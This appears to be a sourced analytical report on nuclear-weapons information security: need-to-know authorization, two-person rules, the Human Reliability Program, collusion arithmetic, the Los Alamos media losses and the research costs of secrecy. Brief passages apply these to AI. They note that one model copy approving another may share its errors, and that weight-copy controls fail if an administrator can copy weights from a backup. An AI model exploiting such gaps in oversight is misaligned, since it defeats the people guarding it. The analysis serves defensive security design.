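The new orders on weapon data and use control do not mention the database. But the Department of Energy still requires laboratories to confirm outside recipients through a program coordinator at NNSA before sending them weapon data, so the coordinator must have some record to check, though it may no longer be the same database.

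### What the 2026 orders kept and left out

The differences from the older orders are mostly in how often somebody must look again at an access decision that has already been made.

| Practice | 2010 and 2011 orders | 2026 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets an authorization | A named individual; no approval for organizations, groups or positions | A specific individual; no explicit ban on group approval |
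| Renewal | Sigma 14 and 15 authorizations last at most one year | No time limit stated |
| Counterintelligence | Evaluation, with a possible random polygraph | The regulation appears only as a reference |
| Inventory | Annual count of all Sigma 14 matter | No annual count; Top Secret weapon data is still accountable |
| Lists of authorized people | Current and historical lists at each site | Staff must document approvals under local procedures |
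| Training for Sigma 14 and 15 | Before access, then at least every two years | "Sufficient training", with no interval |
| SIPRNet | Barred for Sigmas 14, 15 and 18 | Barred for all Sigma data |

The department clearly kept individual authorization. Its definition of need-to-know still refers to a specific person, so approving everyone in a division at once would be hard to reconcile with it, even without the old ban. The department now leaves much of the rest to sites, which may well continue the older practices.

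The Department of Energy requires sites to follow local procedures, their own security plans and directives from the Use Control Program Coordinator, as well as the department's order. Any of these could still require annual renewal. Sandia National Laboratories' *Getting Started with Classified* tells employees that two laboratory policies contain much of what they need to know about working with classified information, so the order was never their only source of rules.

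An order that the department has canceled can remain binding at a weapons laboratory until the department amends that laboratory's contract, because cancellation does not by itself change a contractor's obligation to comply.

The polygraph is the clearest example of a practice that probably continues even though the new order does not mention it. In 2010 the Department of Energy treated people with Sigma 14 or Sigma 15 access as covered by 10 CFR Part 709, a separate federal regulation that requires a counterintelligence evaluation. Anyone who refused the evaluation lost that access. The department cannot repeal a regulation by reissuing an internal order, and it still cites Part 709.

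It is also unclear when each difference arose. The department amended the order in May 2020 before replacing it in August 2026, so it could have dropped some of the 2010 requirements with that first change.

If sites did stop renewing authorizations every year, that would matter more to need-to-know than the lack of an annual document count. A count can show that a document is missing, but renewal requires someone to check whether the engineer still works on locks and so still needs the data.

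### Where the procedure is weak

Reviewers have criticized the principle of need to know less than the way people apply it. The Department of Energy's *Interim Report* (June 2000), a review of its own system, concluded that restricting access to trustworthy people with a need to know was a sound approach. It also found that Livermore was adequately carrying out important requirements for protecting weapons data, although a few areas needed attention. In August 2001 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a report titled *DOE Needs to Improve Control Over Classified Information*.

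The physicist at Livermore is not well placed to judge the engineer's need. He knows what is in the report but may know little about her project, and she cannot be sure what the report contains until she reads it. If they have worked together before, he will probably take her word for it. If they haven't, he may refuse because he could get into trouble for a leak and will get little credit for helping another laboratory's project.

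Neither of the 2026 orders requires the physicist to write down his reasons. A later investigator could find out from the coordinator why the engineer had Sigma 15 access, but might have to rely on the physicist's memory to learn why he sent her this report. Without written reasons, it is also hard to tell whether holders across the laboratories apply similar standards.

Access can also outlast the job that justified it. Suppose the engineer moves to a project on batteries after three years. Her authorization remains active until it expires or someone at Sandia removes it, and her old colleagues may keep sending her Sigma 15 documents out of habit. They are supposed to ask about her specific need each time, but they could easily come to treat her active authorization as sufficient proof of it.

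Employers understandably want to attach access to jobs, because the work stays the same when someone new takes over and a fresh application would delay it. Even the Department of Energy's strict 2010 order allowed the Pentagon to designate certain positions for continuing access to Sigma 14 or Sigma 15 data.

Los Alamos may have given too many people access to weapons drawings by granting it to whole groups. NNSA rules prohibited giving "entire organizations or functional groups" need-to-know access to the drawings, according to an audit quoted in *Audit Finds Sloppy Oversight of Nuclear Weapons* (2014). The auditors noted a potential violation of the department's access rules at the laboratory. A potential violation in 2014 is limited evidence of how common the practice was or whether it continues, but it shows that a written ban may not be enough.

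The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General began the audit reported in *National Nuclear Security Administration Nuclear Weapons Systems Configuration Management* (2014) after allegations that NNSA had incomplete records of its weapons and managed classified drawings so poorly that people could make unauthorized changes to them. The office found that an information system at Los Alamos did allow changes to classified drawings without the approved procedure.

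Need-to-know rules do little to prevent unauthorized changes, since an engineer may need to read a drawing but have no authority to alter it. A laboratory has to decide separately who may edit a file.

The same auditors found people who could not get information they needed. At Sandia, officials responsible for neutron generators, a component of nuclear weapons, could not locate 16 of 36 drawings, and neither could the auditors. *Audit Finds Sloppy Oversight of Nuclear Weapons* reports that the Inspector General also described a case in which record-keeping problems delayed production of a component by a year and added $20 million to $25 million in costs. People went without this information because the laboratory had lost track of its documents, not because anyone had denied them access.

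Computers make excessive access harder to notice. If the engineer asks for one report on paper, the physicist hands her only that report. On a computer, an administrator often finds it easier to grant access to a whole folder than to each file in it. If Livermore kept the lock report in a folder with 200 others, one approval would let her read and copy them all.

Taken literally, the 2026 rule requires a need to know for the specific information, so it would not allow this unless she needed everything in the folder. Livermore could comply by making the folders smaller, but then someone would have to maintain many more permissions and answer many more requests. If people wait too long for files they plainly need, managers will be under pressure to make the folders bigger again.

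Logs of what people open could help by recording that the engineer had read 150 reports when her project called for one, though not whether she had a good reason. An AI company's models and code exist almost entirely as files on computers, so for most need-to-know decisions, somebody would set a permission in advance and later have to work out from a log whether it was too broad.

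## Two-person rules: what they cover and what they assume

Under the two-person concept, no lone individual has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive, which is an assembly of nuclear material and conventional explosives that can produce a nuclear detonation. A technician taking a warhead apart, for example, may not be alone with it. An engineer with the right authorization, however, may take a Sigma 14 report out of a safe and read it alone.

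The current rule is an attachment to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026), another of the orders dated 5 August 2026. The order is mostly about preventing accidents, and the two-person concept guards against honest mistakes as well as sabotage. This probably makes the requirement for a second person easier to accept, since a partner who notices a skipped step is useful even if nobody attempts sabotage.

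### When a weapon needs two people

A two-person team must be in the nuclear explosive area, the part of a site where this work happens, unless the weapon is protected by a dual-lock system or by another security system that the department's safety study group has evaluated. The attachment does not define a dual-lock system, but the name suggests two locks that no single person can open. Locks let a plant store a weapon overnight without keeping two people there to watch it.

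The Department of Energy also requires two people for test equipment that connects to a weapon's circuits, and for some steps in assembling and checking mock weapons. A mock weapon cannot produce a nuclear detonation, but someone might swap it for a real one. NNSA's field offices can add other operations. The order does not apply to emergency response teams, or to certain experiments in Nevada whose design keeps them from starting a self-sustaining nuclear reaction.

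In a two-person team, each member must be certified by the Human Reliability Program (HRP), a continuing review of a person's health, behavior and trustworthiness. Each must also have authorized access to the area and understand the technical task and the safety and security rules that apply to it. Each must be in a position to detect a wrong or unauthorized act and respond to it. A guard who has not learned how to disassemble the warhead would therefore not count as the technician's partner, even if he watched her closely.

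For most work, the team only has to meet those basic requirements, which the department calls zone coverage. The department requires closer supervision, called person-to-person coverage, when a weapon is particularly vulnerable to a mistake or a deliberate act. This applies, for example, when the weapon's conventional high explosive is exposed or the weapon is connected to test equipment.

Under person-to-person coverage, nobody may be alone within about six feet of the weapon. Both team members must watch every operation and are responsible for its safety. Someone reads each step of the written procedure aloud, the team carries it out, and someone records that it is finished, in that order. A third person must do the reading unless both workers can step away from the weapon while one of them reads.

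Because the steps are read aloud, the partner knows what should happen next. If the technician reaches for a tool that isn't in the step, her partner can object before she uses it. This works because the job is a fixed sequence of visible actions written down in advance.

The team can step back when nobody is working on the weapon, but must still be able to see anyone who approaches. Physical barriers can also reduce the supervision needed. If a cover prevents a lone person from getting immediate access to the vulnerable parts, zone coverage is enough.

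### How a person gets certified

The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2002) proposed merging two older programs for checking people in critical jobs into one, the Human Reliability Program (HRP). The regulation followed in 2004. Its revision, *Human Reliability Program* (2018), sets out who needs certification and how they get it.

The program covers people who work with nuclear explosives and people with access to the category of nuclear material that needs the strongest protection. It also covers some people who handle only information. Anyone whose position gives access to information about weaknesses in the systems that protect weapons during transport must be certified. But the published order on Sigma 14, which covers weaknesses of the weapons themselves, does not mention the program.

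Managers can nominate other positions that could seriously affect national security. But they must first check whether a physical barrier or another control would make certification unnecessary, and use that control if feasible.

Suppose a technician applies to join an assembly team at Pantex, the plant in Texas where the United States assembles and dismantles its warheads. She needs a Q clearance, and she must sign releases that allow the program to collect and share information about her. Her employer also gives the program's doctor and psychologist an analysis of the job, without which they may not examine her. She then goes through these steps:

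| Step | Who carries it out | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Training in the program's rules | The site | Before certification, then every year |
| Supervisory review | Her supervisor, from personal knowledge | Before certification, then every year |
| Medical assessment | A designated doctor | Before certification, then every year |
| Psychological interview | A designated psychologist | Before certification, then every year |
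| Psychological test | A designated psychologist | Before certification, then every third year |
| Drug and alcohol tests | Testing staff | Before certification, then at random at least once every 12 months |
| Management evaluation | The official who manages the program at the site | Before certification, then every year |
| Security review | The department's personnel security staff | Before certification, then every year |

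A federal certifying official makes the final decision on whether to certify a worker under the Human Reliability Program (HRP). The Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for HRP certification* requires the official to resolve any doubt about the worker's eligibility against certification. It also bars anyone who has used a hallucinogen in the past five years. Some positions also require a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph.

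Certification changes her daily life more than a clearance does. She may not drink alcohol in the eight hours before a scheduled shift on nuclear explosives. If she does not appear within two hours of being called for a random test, the site treats her as having refused it. She must report any physical or mental condition that requires medication or treatment. After five consecutive days of sick leave, she must see one of the program's medical staff before returning to normal duties.

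She must also report concerning behavior by her colleagues, including her partner, to a supervisor, the medical staff or the official who manages the program. The Department of Energy's list of behavior that supervisors should treat as a concern includes deceit, repeated financial irresponsibility, uncontrolled anger and signs of unusual stress.

If a supervisor reasonably believes that a certified worker has become unreliable, the supervisor must immediately take her off duties that require certification and keep her out of the areas that hold the most sensitive material, even with an escort. The supervisor must inform the management official within 24 hours, and the official then looks into the case. If the department later revokes her certification, she can ask for reconsideration or a hearing, but an applicant whom the program turns down has no right to either.

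The obvious weakness is that she may hide a problem to keep her job. The Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?*, an undated guide for employees, addresses this fear by explaining that removal is a precaution and not, in itself, a reason to lose pay. She might still keep quiet about depression if she expects reporting it to mean months away from the work she trained for.

The program is probably better at finding people whose judgment has become impaired than at finding a disciplined spy. A drinking problem may show up in a breath test or in a colleague's report. A doctor or supervisor is likely to notice little about someone who is healthy, sober and pleasant but has decided to help another government. Finding that person depends mostly on the security review and any counterintelligence evaluation.

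### Why weapons data usually needs only one person

When a Sigma 14 or Sigma 15 document is out of its safe, only one authorized person has to stay with it. The Department of Energy says the same rule applies to Sigma 14 and Sigma 15 hardware unless another order, such as the one on nuclear explosives, requires more.

No public Department of Energy order appears to impose a general two-person rule on weapons data. The department's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) requires its sites to follow the HRP regulation where it applies and to assess how someone might misuse a weapon, but it contains no two-person rule. The natural place for such a rule would have been the department's *Information Security* (2011), which the department canceled on 5 August 2026.

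Its replacement leaves most details about classified documents to federal regulations and to each site's security plan. The Department of Energy says an approved plan has the same force as a department order. The public generally cannot read these plans, so Los Alamos or Livermore could require two people for some documents without any outsider knowing. A laboratory's contract can also keep older requirements in force.

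There are good reasons not to extend the two-person rule to all weapons data. If a technician steals a component, a partner can see it happen and the missing part can be noticed later, but neither is true when an engineer memorizes a design. Designers also spend much of their time reading, so requiring a second person for every classified file would roughly double the staff needed for ordinary research.

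Two-person rules can also conflict with need to know. If the partner has to understand the task well enough to recognize a wrong act, the partner of someone reading a Sigma 14 report probably has to be allowed to read it too. A laboratory could pair people who are already approved to read the report. If too few of them were in the building, it would have to approve more readers to protect the information from misuse by the existing ones.

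### Where information does get a second person

Governments use two-person rules for some information, mostly information that works like a physical key. U.S. communications security rules require two people to control Top Secret cryptographic keys, because one person with a copied key could read everything the key protects. The military applies a similar rule to the codes and devices that authenticate nuclear orders. The Department of Energy's use control order cites the joint policy on that material but does not reproduce the policy's procedures.

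The two-person rule for Top Secret documents is narrower. The Pentagon's 2006 security manual for contractors required two people to destroy Top Secret material but only one to destroy Secret material. The second person could confirm that the document had been destroyed. The manual did not require a second person to be present while a contractor read a Top Secret document.

In 2010, after an Army intelligence analyst copied hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents from classified networks, the Pentagon restricted removable media on its classified computers. It also introduced two-person handling for moving data from classified to unclassified systems. A two-person rule works much better for copying than for reading, because copying files to a disc takes a few minutes and produces an object that a second person can inspect.

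System administrators are a harder case because their job gives them access to files they don't need to read. Edward Snowden was a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, when he took a large collection of its documents. In June 2013 Keith Alexander, the agency's director, said it would adopt a two-person rule for its roughly 1,000 system administrators.

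An administrator's partner has a harder job than a technician's partner at Pantex. The technician follows a procedure read aloud, while an administrator may type dozens of commands to fix a fault that nobody predicted. The partner needs to understand each command before it runs, because otherwise only the administrator knows what is happening.

### How much protection a partner adds

A simple calculation shows how much the protection from a two-person rule depends on who the partner is. The numbers are illustrative, because nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many people in these jobs would betray their employer.

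Suppose that p, the share of staff who would do so, is 0.001. A bad insider who works alone needs no help, but if the site assigns her a partner at random, and any honest partner would stop her, she succeeds only if the partner is bad too. The chance of that is also 0.001, so the rule makes her success a thousand times less likely.

Partners are rarely independent of each other, however. They may be friends, share a grievance against the same manager, or have come to the site through the same recruiter. Let r be the correlation between partners, where 0 means that one partner's loyalty tells you nothing about the other's and 1 means that they are always alike. The chance that both people in a pair are bad is then p² + rp(1 − p). Dividing this by p, the chance that the first person is bad, gives the chance that a bad insider's partner is also bad:

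p + r(1 − p)

With p = 0.001 and r = 0.1, this comes to 0.001 + 0.0999, or about 0.10, so the protection falls from a thousandfold to about tenfold.

| Correlation between partners (r) | Chance that a bad insider's partner is also bad | Reduction in her chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 1,000-fold |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | About 91-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.101 | About 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | About 2-fold |

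Better screening does not fix this. If the HRP became ten times better at keeping out disloyal people, so that p fell to 0.0001, the site would have a tenth as many bad insiders. But if r stayed at 0.1, each remaining one would still have a bad partner about one time in ten.

Inattention has the same effect as correlation. Suppose that partners are independent but an honest partner fails to notice a bad act with probability m. The insider then succeeds with probability p + m(1 − p), the same formula with m in place of r. A partner who misses one act in ten therefore weakens the rule as much as a correlation of 0.1. If a site has both problems at this level, the insider's chance of success is about 0.19, so the rule reduces it only about fivefold.

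The calculation also assumes a single attempt, but an insider can wait for another partner. If she got a new random partner on each of 250 shifts, the chance that at least one of them was bad would be about 22 percent. The risk is lower than that because she would have to find out which one. Most of the people she approached would be honest, and the HRP requires them to report her.

### Where partners fail

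The calculation depends on the assumption that an honest partner would act. Air Force missile launch officers work in pairs and go through a reliability program much like the HRP. Yet in January 2014 the Air Force said it had identified 92 officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, close to half of the base's launch crews, who had cheated on a proficiency test or known about the cheating without reporting it.

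Cheating on a test is much less serious than stealing a weapon, and many officers who shared answers would surely have reported a theft, so we cannot get a value for r from Malmstrom. But the case does show that people who passed the same screening can break a rule together for a long time while their colleagues say nothing. A site that relies on partners to report small violations, such as a skipped step, should probably worry about this more than one that relies on them only to stop a theft.

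Assigning partners at random and rotating them would make friendships and private arrangements less of a problem. This is difficult at a small site, and it may be harder now that the Department of Energy tells contractors to enroll only as many people in the HRP as effective operations need. A smaller pool means fewer people to screen and fewer with dangerous access, but the same two technicians will also work together more often.

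The best measurements of inattention come from hospitals, where a second nurse often has to check a drug before a patient receives it. In a study published in 2021, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Hospital rules required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses. Only 36 of them, or 1 percent, got an independent check, in which the second nurse worked without hints from the first. In about 92 percent of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second.

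For doses that required a double-check, there was no significant link between checking and fewer errors. When nurses chose to double-check a dose that did not require it, errors were less likely. This may be because nurses check more carefully when they think a dose deserves it than when they have to check everything. But the checks were not assigned at random, so nurses who volunteered for them may also have been more careful in general.

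The hospital figures may overstate how well checking by a second person would work for security, because a nurse is looking for a colleague's honest mistake, while a weapons technician's partner may have to notice a deliberate act that someone has tried to disguise. On the other hand, a team at Pantex has only one weapon to watch, while a nurse has a ward of other patients waiting.

The reader-worker procedure deals with part of this problem. The partner hears the instruction from an approved document, not from the colleague whose work he is checking, so he has an independent idea of what should happen. An administrator who asks a colleague to approve a command and explains what it does is more like the first nurse, because the colleague may check the explanation instead of the command.

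If the second approver were an AI agent checking another copy of the same model, their errors could be extremely correlated, since an input that misled one copy might well mislead the other.

A two-person rule does not help if the insider can avoid having a partner. Probability is the wrong measure of such a gap because she will not choose her route at random. If nine doors require two people and the tenth requires one, she will use the tenth. The department's rule for weapons is strong partly because it applies to the weapon itself rather than to a particular door, so a team or approved locks must protect the weapon wherever it is in the area.

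A two-person rule has to cover every way of reaching the data, and computer networks have many. In 2016, three years after Snowden's leaks, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the NSA had still not consistently secured its server racks. An AI company that requires a second engineer to approve every copy of its model weights would have the same problem if one administrator, acting alone, could still copy them from a backup.

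## What compartments and media controls have cost research

Los Alamos began as an exception to the security rules of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that created it and built the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the project, wanted each person to know only what the job required. Most workers at the uranium and plutonium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, did not know what the product was for.

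Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, got Groves to accept looser rules for its scientists. They could discuss almost any part of the work with each other, and they met for a weekly colloquium on the bomb's unsolved problems. Groves disliked the colloquium, but the scientists had little contact with outsiders because the laboratory stood on a remote mesa and the Army censored the mail and restricted travel.

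### What the wartime accounts can prove

Leo Szilard, a physicist who worked on the project in Chicago, told Congress after the war that compartments had delayed the bomb by about eighteen months. Because different groups held the relevant facts, he said, people failed to see that the country could separate enough of the light isotope of uranium for a bomb.

Szilard's eighteen-month estimate depends on imagining a project that never existed. His case against Groves is also weakened by the timing. British calculations had helped persuade American leaders by the end of 1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible, so the failure he described came mostly before Groves took charge in September 1942. Szilard also had reason to resent Groves, who had tried to remove him from the project.

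A better example is the Army's delay in using a method for slightly enriching uranium developed by Philip Abelson, a physicist at the Naval Research Laboratory. The Army's project knew of his work but judged it unsuitable for doing all the enrichment. In spring 1944 Oppenheimer learned more about it and realized that Abelson's product could feed the other enrichment plants, and Groves quickly had a plant built. Groves told a government hearing in 1954 that not seeing this earlier was among his greatest regrets. Separation between the Army and Navy programs probably added to the delay, but nobody can say how many weeks.

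In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), Groves defended compartments as the heart of security and a way to keep people working on their own jobs. His evidence was that the project succeeded in under three years. This success doesn't show that compartments helped, because there was no similar project without them to compare it with, and the bomb's designers worked in the part of the project that had the fewest. His argument is more plausible for the plants, where most workers repeated a known procedure.

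The closest thing to a measurement is a story that the physicist Richard Feynman told in a 1975 lecture. His computing group at Los Alamos included young soldiers who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. The group had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell the soldiers what they were working on, the group finished nine in three months, a ninefold increase in speed. Feynman credited the explanation, but the group had also gained experience and found ways to run several problems at once, and he was recalling this three decades later.

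Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass all gave the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb while working at Los Alamos, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design. Fuchs would have known much of what he passed on even without the colloquium, because he was a theorist working on the bomb's implosion system and needed the information for his job. He had also given the Soviets information about uranium enrichment while in New York, before he moved to Los Alamos.

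Greenglass was a machinist, and stricter compartments would probably have kept him from some of the information he passed on, but that information was much cruder than what Fuchs supplied. At Oak Ridge, the Soviet agent George Koval had wide access because his job was to monitor radiation around the site. These cases suggest that compartments inside Los Alamos would have kept relatively little from the Soviets, since Fuchs, their best source, had a need to know.

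### The hard drives behind the photocopier

In 2000 the laboratory lost track of two hard drives, each about the size of a deck of cards. They belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, which locates and disables stolen or improvised nuclear devices. The team used the drives in laptops it carried on missions.

The former senator Howard Baker and the former congressman Lee Hamilton reviewed the loss for the government in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (2000). They reported that the drives were missing for at least six weeks, from 7 May to 16 June, and possibly for five months. Staff found them behind a photocopier, inside the guarded area of the weapon design division but outside the vault where they belonged. The rules required a report within eight hours, but senior managers first heard of the loss on 1 June.

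The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that nobody could narrow down the date because people cleared for the vault did not have to sign in or out. Los Alamos had also stopped tracking individual Secret RD documents by 1993, after the government dropped the requirement to save money. John Browne, the laboratory's director, told Congress about this change and argued for a return to more formal tracking. Nobody seems to have compared what the laboratory saved by ending the records with what it later spent on investigating without them.

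*Weaknesses in Classified Information Security Controls at DOE's Nuclear Weapon Laboratories* (Browne, 2000) lists the new controls, which were fairly simple. They included vault logs, barcodes on portable storage media that held Secret RD, and shorter access lists. The laboratory cut the number of people allowed into the weapon design division's workspace without an escort from about 1,300 to 600. If the work went on much as before, about 700 people had not needed unescorted access.

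Baker and Hamilton were more worried about the reaction to the loss than about the new barcodes. After interviewing staff, they described a devastating effect on morale and productivity. Colleagues were facing a grand jury, and some had taken second mortgages to pay lawyers. The interviews are good evidence that people were frightened, but because Baker and Hamilton gave no figures for research output before and after, they are weak evidence of how much output fell.

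The loss to research is easier to estimate in one of their examples. Changes to the rules had left some employees unable to run programs they needed, because the programs took longer than the time between bathroom breaks. A researcher in that position loses the whole calculation, even if the laboratory grants access to the data quickly.

### Two disks that never existed

Losses continued after the 2000 reforms. In December 2003 Los Alamos could not find ten disks and halted some of its work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*. On 7 July 2004, an inventory showed two more classified disks missing. A week later a laser partially blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection.

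On 16 July the laboratory's director, Peter Nanos, stopped all work except activities that he and federal officials considered critical. The stand-down officially ended on 27 May 2005, more than ten months later. *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), shows that most people resumed at least some of their work much sooner.

| Risk level | Number of activities | Examples | When almost all had resumed |
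|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 341 | Administration, unclassified computing | Mid-August 2004 |
| 2 | 25 | Light laboratory work, routine industrial work | November 2004 |
| 3 | 18 | Nuclear materials, classified removable media | February 2005 |

Some dangerous activities, such as explosive tests for urgent weapons programs, continued throughout under special supervision. They were the last to return to normal.

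The two disks had never existed. Someone had created inventory numbers for them, and employees later falsified the records to hide the mistake. By mid-August 2004, press reports were already blaming a mix-up over barcodes, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos halts work in wake of apparent security breach* (2004). The Department of Energy confirmed in January 2005 that the disks had never existed. It also cut the fee of the University of California, which ran the laboratory, by $5.1 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Slew of Safety, Security Weaknesses Found at Los Alamos* (2005).

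Any inventory system can produce false alarms like this. Before the stand-down, Los Alamos held about 35,000 pieces of classified removable media. If the records were wrong for a hypothetical one piece in 10,000, a perfect count would still find three or four discrepancies, and some would look exactly like thefts. Two phantom disks in 35,000 is a lower error rate than that. A laboratory that treats every discrepancy as a possible theft therefore needs a quick way to check its own records before it stops work.

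### $121 million or $370 million

The laboratory estimated that the stand-down cost $121 million. NNSA calculated an upper bound of $370 million.

| Cost | Los Alamos estimate | NNSA upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Labor in research programs | $74 million | $196 million |
| Support | $23 million | $154 million |
| Materials, subcontractors and other nonlabor costs | $24 million | $20 million |
| Total | $121 million | $370 million |

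The main disagreement was over how to count the cost of people who had resumed only part of their work. In GAO's example, a unit has daily labor costs of $10,000, and its staff spend 40 percent of their time on low-risk work. Once the low-risk work resumed, Los Alamos would count $6,000 a day as the cost of the stand-down, while NNSA would count the full $10,000 until the whole unit was back to normal.

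NNSA officials acknowledged that their method exaggerated the cost. The Los Alamos figure was probably too low, because it left out support staff who had returned to work but served programs that were still closed. Including them would have raised the estimate to about $155 million. The laboratory's estimates of how staff spent their time were also unreliable, because employees had not recorded which hours went to the stand-down. In December 2004 NNSA asked for corrected time records back to October. The laboratory replied that this would take over 16,000 hours and cost $1.6 million, and NNSA dropped the request.

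GAO endorsed neither estimate. Los Alamos spent about $2 billion on operations in fiscal year 2004, so the two estimates equal roughly 6 and 18 percent of that amount.

Neither figure measures the cost of media controls alone, because the stand-down was also a response to accidents and nobody could separate the two causes in the accounts. Costs at the other sites are easier to attribute. On 23 July 2004 the Department of Energy ordered all of them to stop work with the most sensitive removable media until they had counted it. The aim was a complete inventory with specific people responsible for each item, according to the department's *Energy Secretary Abraham Directs Complex-Wide Stand-Down of Classified Operations* (2004). Almost all sites resumed within six weeks, at a reported total cost of $13.2 million, including $4.7 million at Livermore and $2.6 million at Sandia.

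Even that total is probably too low. Several offices reported no cost because they regarded the work as part of their normal duties, and GAO could not verify the numbers.

Losing access to their data delayed researchers' work. Los Alamos scientists could do no classified computing for two months, although the laboratory's supercomputers stayed on and Livermore could use them. The simulation program finished three of that year's 13 milestones late. At Pantex, staff needed information held on Los Alamos media to complete hazard analyses for two weapons. One analysis was about three months late and the other about six.

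Los Alamos was building sensors to detect nuclear explosions for Air Force satellites when the manufacturer recalled a part. A ban on communication during the stand-down kept the Air Force from discussing the recall with the laboratory, which contributed to a four-month delay.

Managers said almost all the affected programs had caught up by the end of fiscal year 2005. They did this partly by canceling less important tests and leaving less time to analyze the results of others. Staff used the pause to write papers, plan, and finish a software quality review.

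### Central libraries and diskless computers

Los Alamos held more than 80,000 pieces of classified removable media before the disks disappeared in late 2003. It cut the total to about 35,000 by moving data to secure networks and destroying the media, and then to 20,000 during the stand-down. Security specialists took charge of the remaining pieces in 20 central libraries. They counted every piece daily until NNSA allowed weekly counts in February 2005.

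Other Department of Energy sites also adopted regular inventories, trained custodians and tamper-proof devices on safes, according to the department's *Inspection Report*. Custodians slow researchers down, because researchers have to borrow disks from a library instead of taking them from their own safes. But custodians also keep a record of who has each disk, which the laboratory lacked in 2000.

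The next step was to switch to diskless workstations, which store no classified data and get their files from a central server over a secure network. Under the conversion at Los Alamos National Laboratory, people in classified offices could no longer write to portable media, and all writable media stayed in places with controlled access. Researchers with diskless workstations don't have to keep a disk safe, but a server failure can stop everyone's work at once.

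The department could have done this earlier. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham proposed diskless computers for all the laboratories in May 2004, two months before the stand-down, and planned to have them in place within five years. Nextgov's *Taming the wild west* (2004) reports that security experts had proposed a similar plan four years before that, and that the department never carried it out. A watchdog group's report put the cost of one early plan at $10 million to $15 million, according to Network Computing's *Watchdog*. That is about what the other sites spent counting their media in 2004, though early estimates for government computer systems are often too low.

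No published audit appears to compare the number of lost items before and after the changes, so it is not clear whether losses fell. If every piece is equally likely to go missing, cutting 80,000 pieces to 20,000 should prevent three-quarters of the losses, but better inventories also reveal losses that nobody would have noticed before. Fear of punishment lowers the count by discouraging people from reporting losses. Browne told Congress that Los Alamos averaged around 40 security incidents a year, mostly minor and self-reported, and that he would be suspicious of a much lower number in an organization of 8,000 people.

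In 2006 a contract employee took classified information out of the laboratory, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008). Local police found the printed pages and a portable USB drive by chance during a drug investigation at her home. Counting registered disks cannot reveal a copy made on an unregistered one. Diskless workstations address that weakness more directly, provided all other ports and printers are also controlled.

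### Patents that the government kept secret

Patents provide the best numbers on the discoveries that people fail to make because they never see a colleague's work. The incidents at Los Alamos provide little evidence about these losses.

From 1940 to 1945, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications. An order barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or seeking a patent abroad, and the government withheld the US patent. The government lifted the orders together at the end of the war. The economist Daniel Gross used them to study how secrecy affects later invention.

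Gross (2023) found in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* that companies that received secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the affected classes of technology, and that the effect lasted until at least 1960. Secrecy also restricted the commercial use of inventions. In an earlier draft of the study, secret patent applications filed in 1945 later received 15 percent more citations than those filed in 1940, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019).

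An application from 1940 could remain secret for about five years, while one from 1945 came out within months. The older applications received about 13 percent fewer citations than the newer ones. If secrecy caused all of the difference, each extra year of secrecy reduced citations by a little under 3 percent.

There are reasons to doubt that it did. Five years of war had changed what people worked on, so inventions from 1940 and 1945 differed in other ways. Officials chose applications for their military importance, and companies might have left some of those fields anyway once the military stopped buying. A secrecy order withheld patent rights as well as information, so a company may have turned to other work because it could not protect its invention, even if its researchers knew all about it.

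The secrecy also seems to have worked. The draft found that it reduced follow-on invention and commercial use, but NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* explains that Gross considered part of that effect deliberate. The policy was meant to prevent some follow-on research, such as a German engineer building on an American radar patent.

Evidence from biology suggests that an effect of this size can also occur in peacetime. The private company Celera sequenced some human genes before the public genome project did, and it restricted use of its data for up to about two years. In a 2013 study, the economist Heidi Williams found that those genes later had 20 to 30 percent less research and product development than genes the public project sequenced first. Celera's restrictions were commercial and still let academics get the data on certain terms, so they were milder in some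 respects than a secrecy order.

Fiona Murray and colleagues studied what happened when US academics gained easier access to certain genetically engineered mice in the late 1990s. Follow-on research increased, largely because researchers took it in more varied directions. This is a problem for need-to-know rules, because a researcher can't easily justify a request for information when she has to read it to learn how it would be useful to her.

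All these studies concern barriers between organizations or between inventors and the public. Cleared colleagues inside a weapons laboratory can still share a great deal, so the 15 percent figure doesn't estimate how much a Sigma category hinders research.

### High walls around narrow areas

Reviewers of classification policy have often recommended protecting less information more strictly. In 1995 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended that the Department of Energy closely guard a few sharply defined subjects and relax or end controls on less sensitive ones. It called this approach "high fences around narrow areas".

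Part of the argument is that a laboratory has a limited number of custodians and guards, and that its staff have limited attention and patience. Baker and Hamilton worried that the department had so many rules that they were needlessly complex. One employee told them that a category of sensitive but unclassified information encouraged complacency, and wanted a clear line between classified and unclassified material. The same reasoning supports cutting 80,000 pieces of media to 20,000, which custodians can count every day.

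John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense, led a commission that examined the Energy Department after the hard-drive loss and an espionage investigation of the Los Alamos physicist Wen Ho Lee. In *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he argued that the department's security practices endangered both science and security. If that is right, removing some controls could help research without weakening security.

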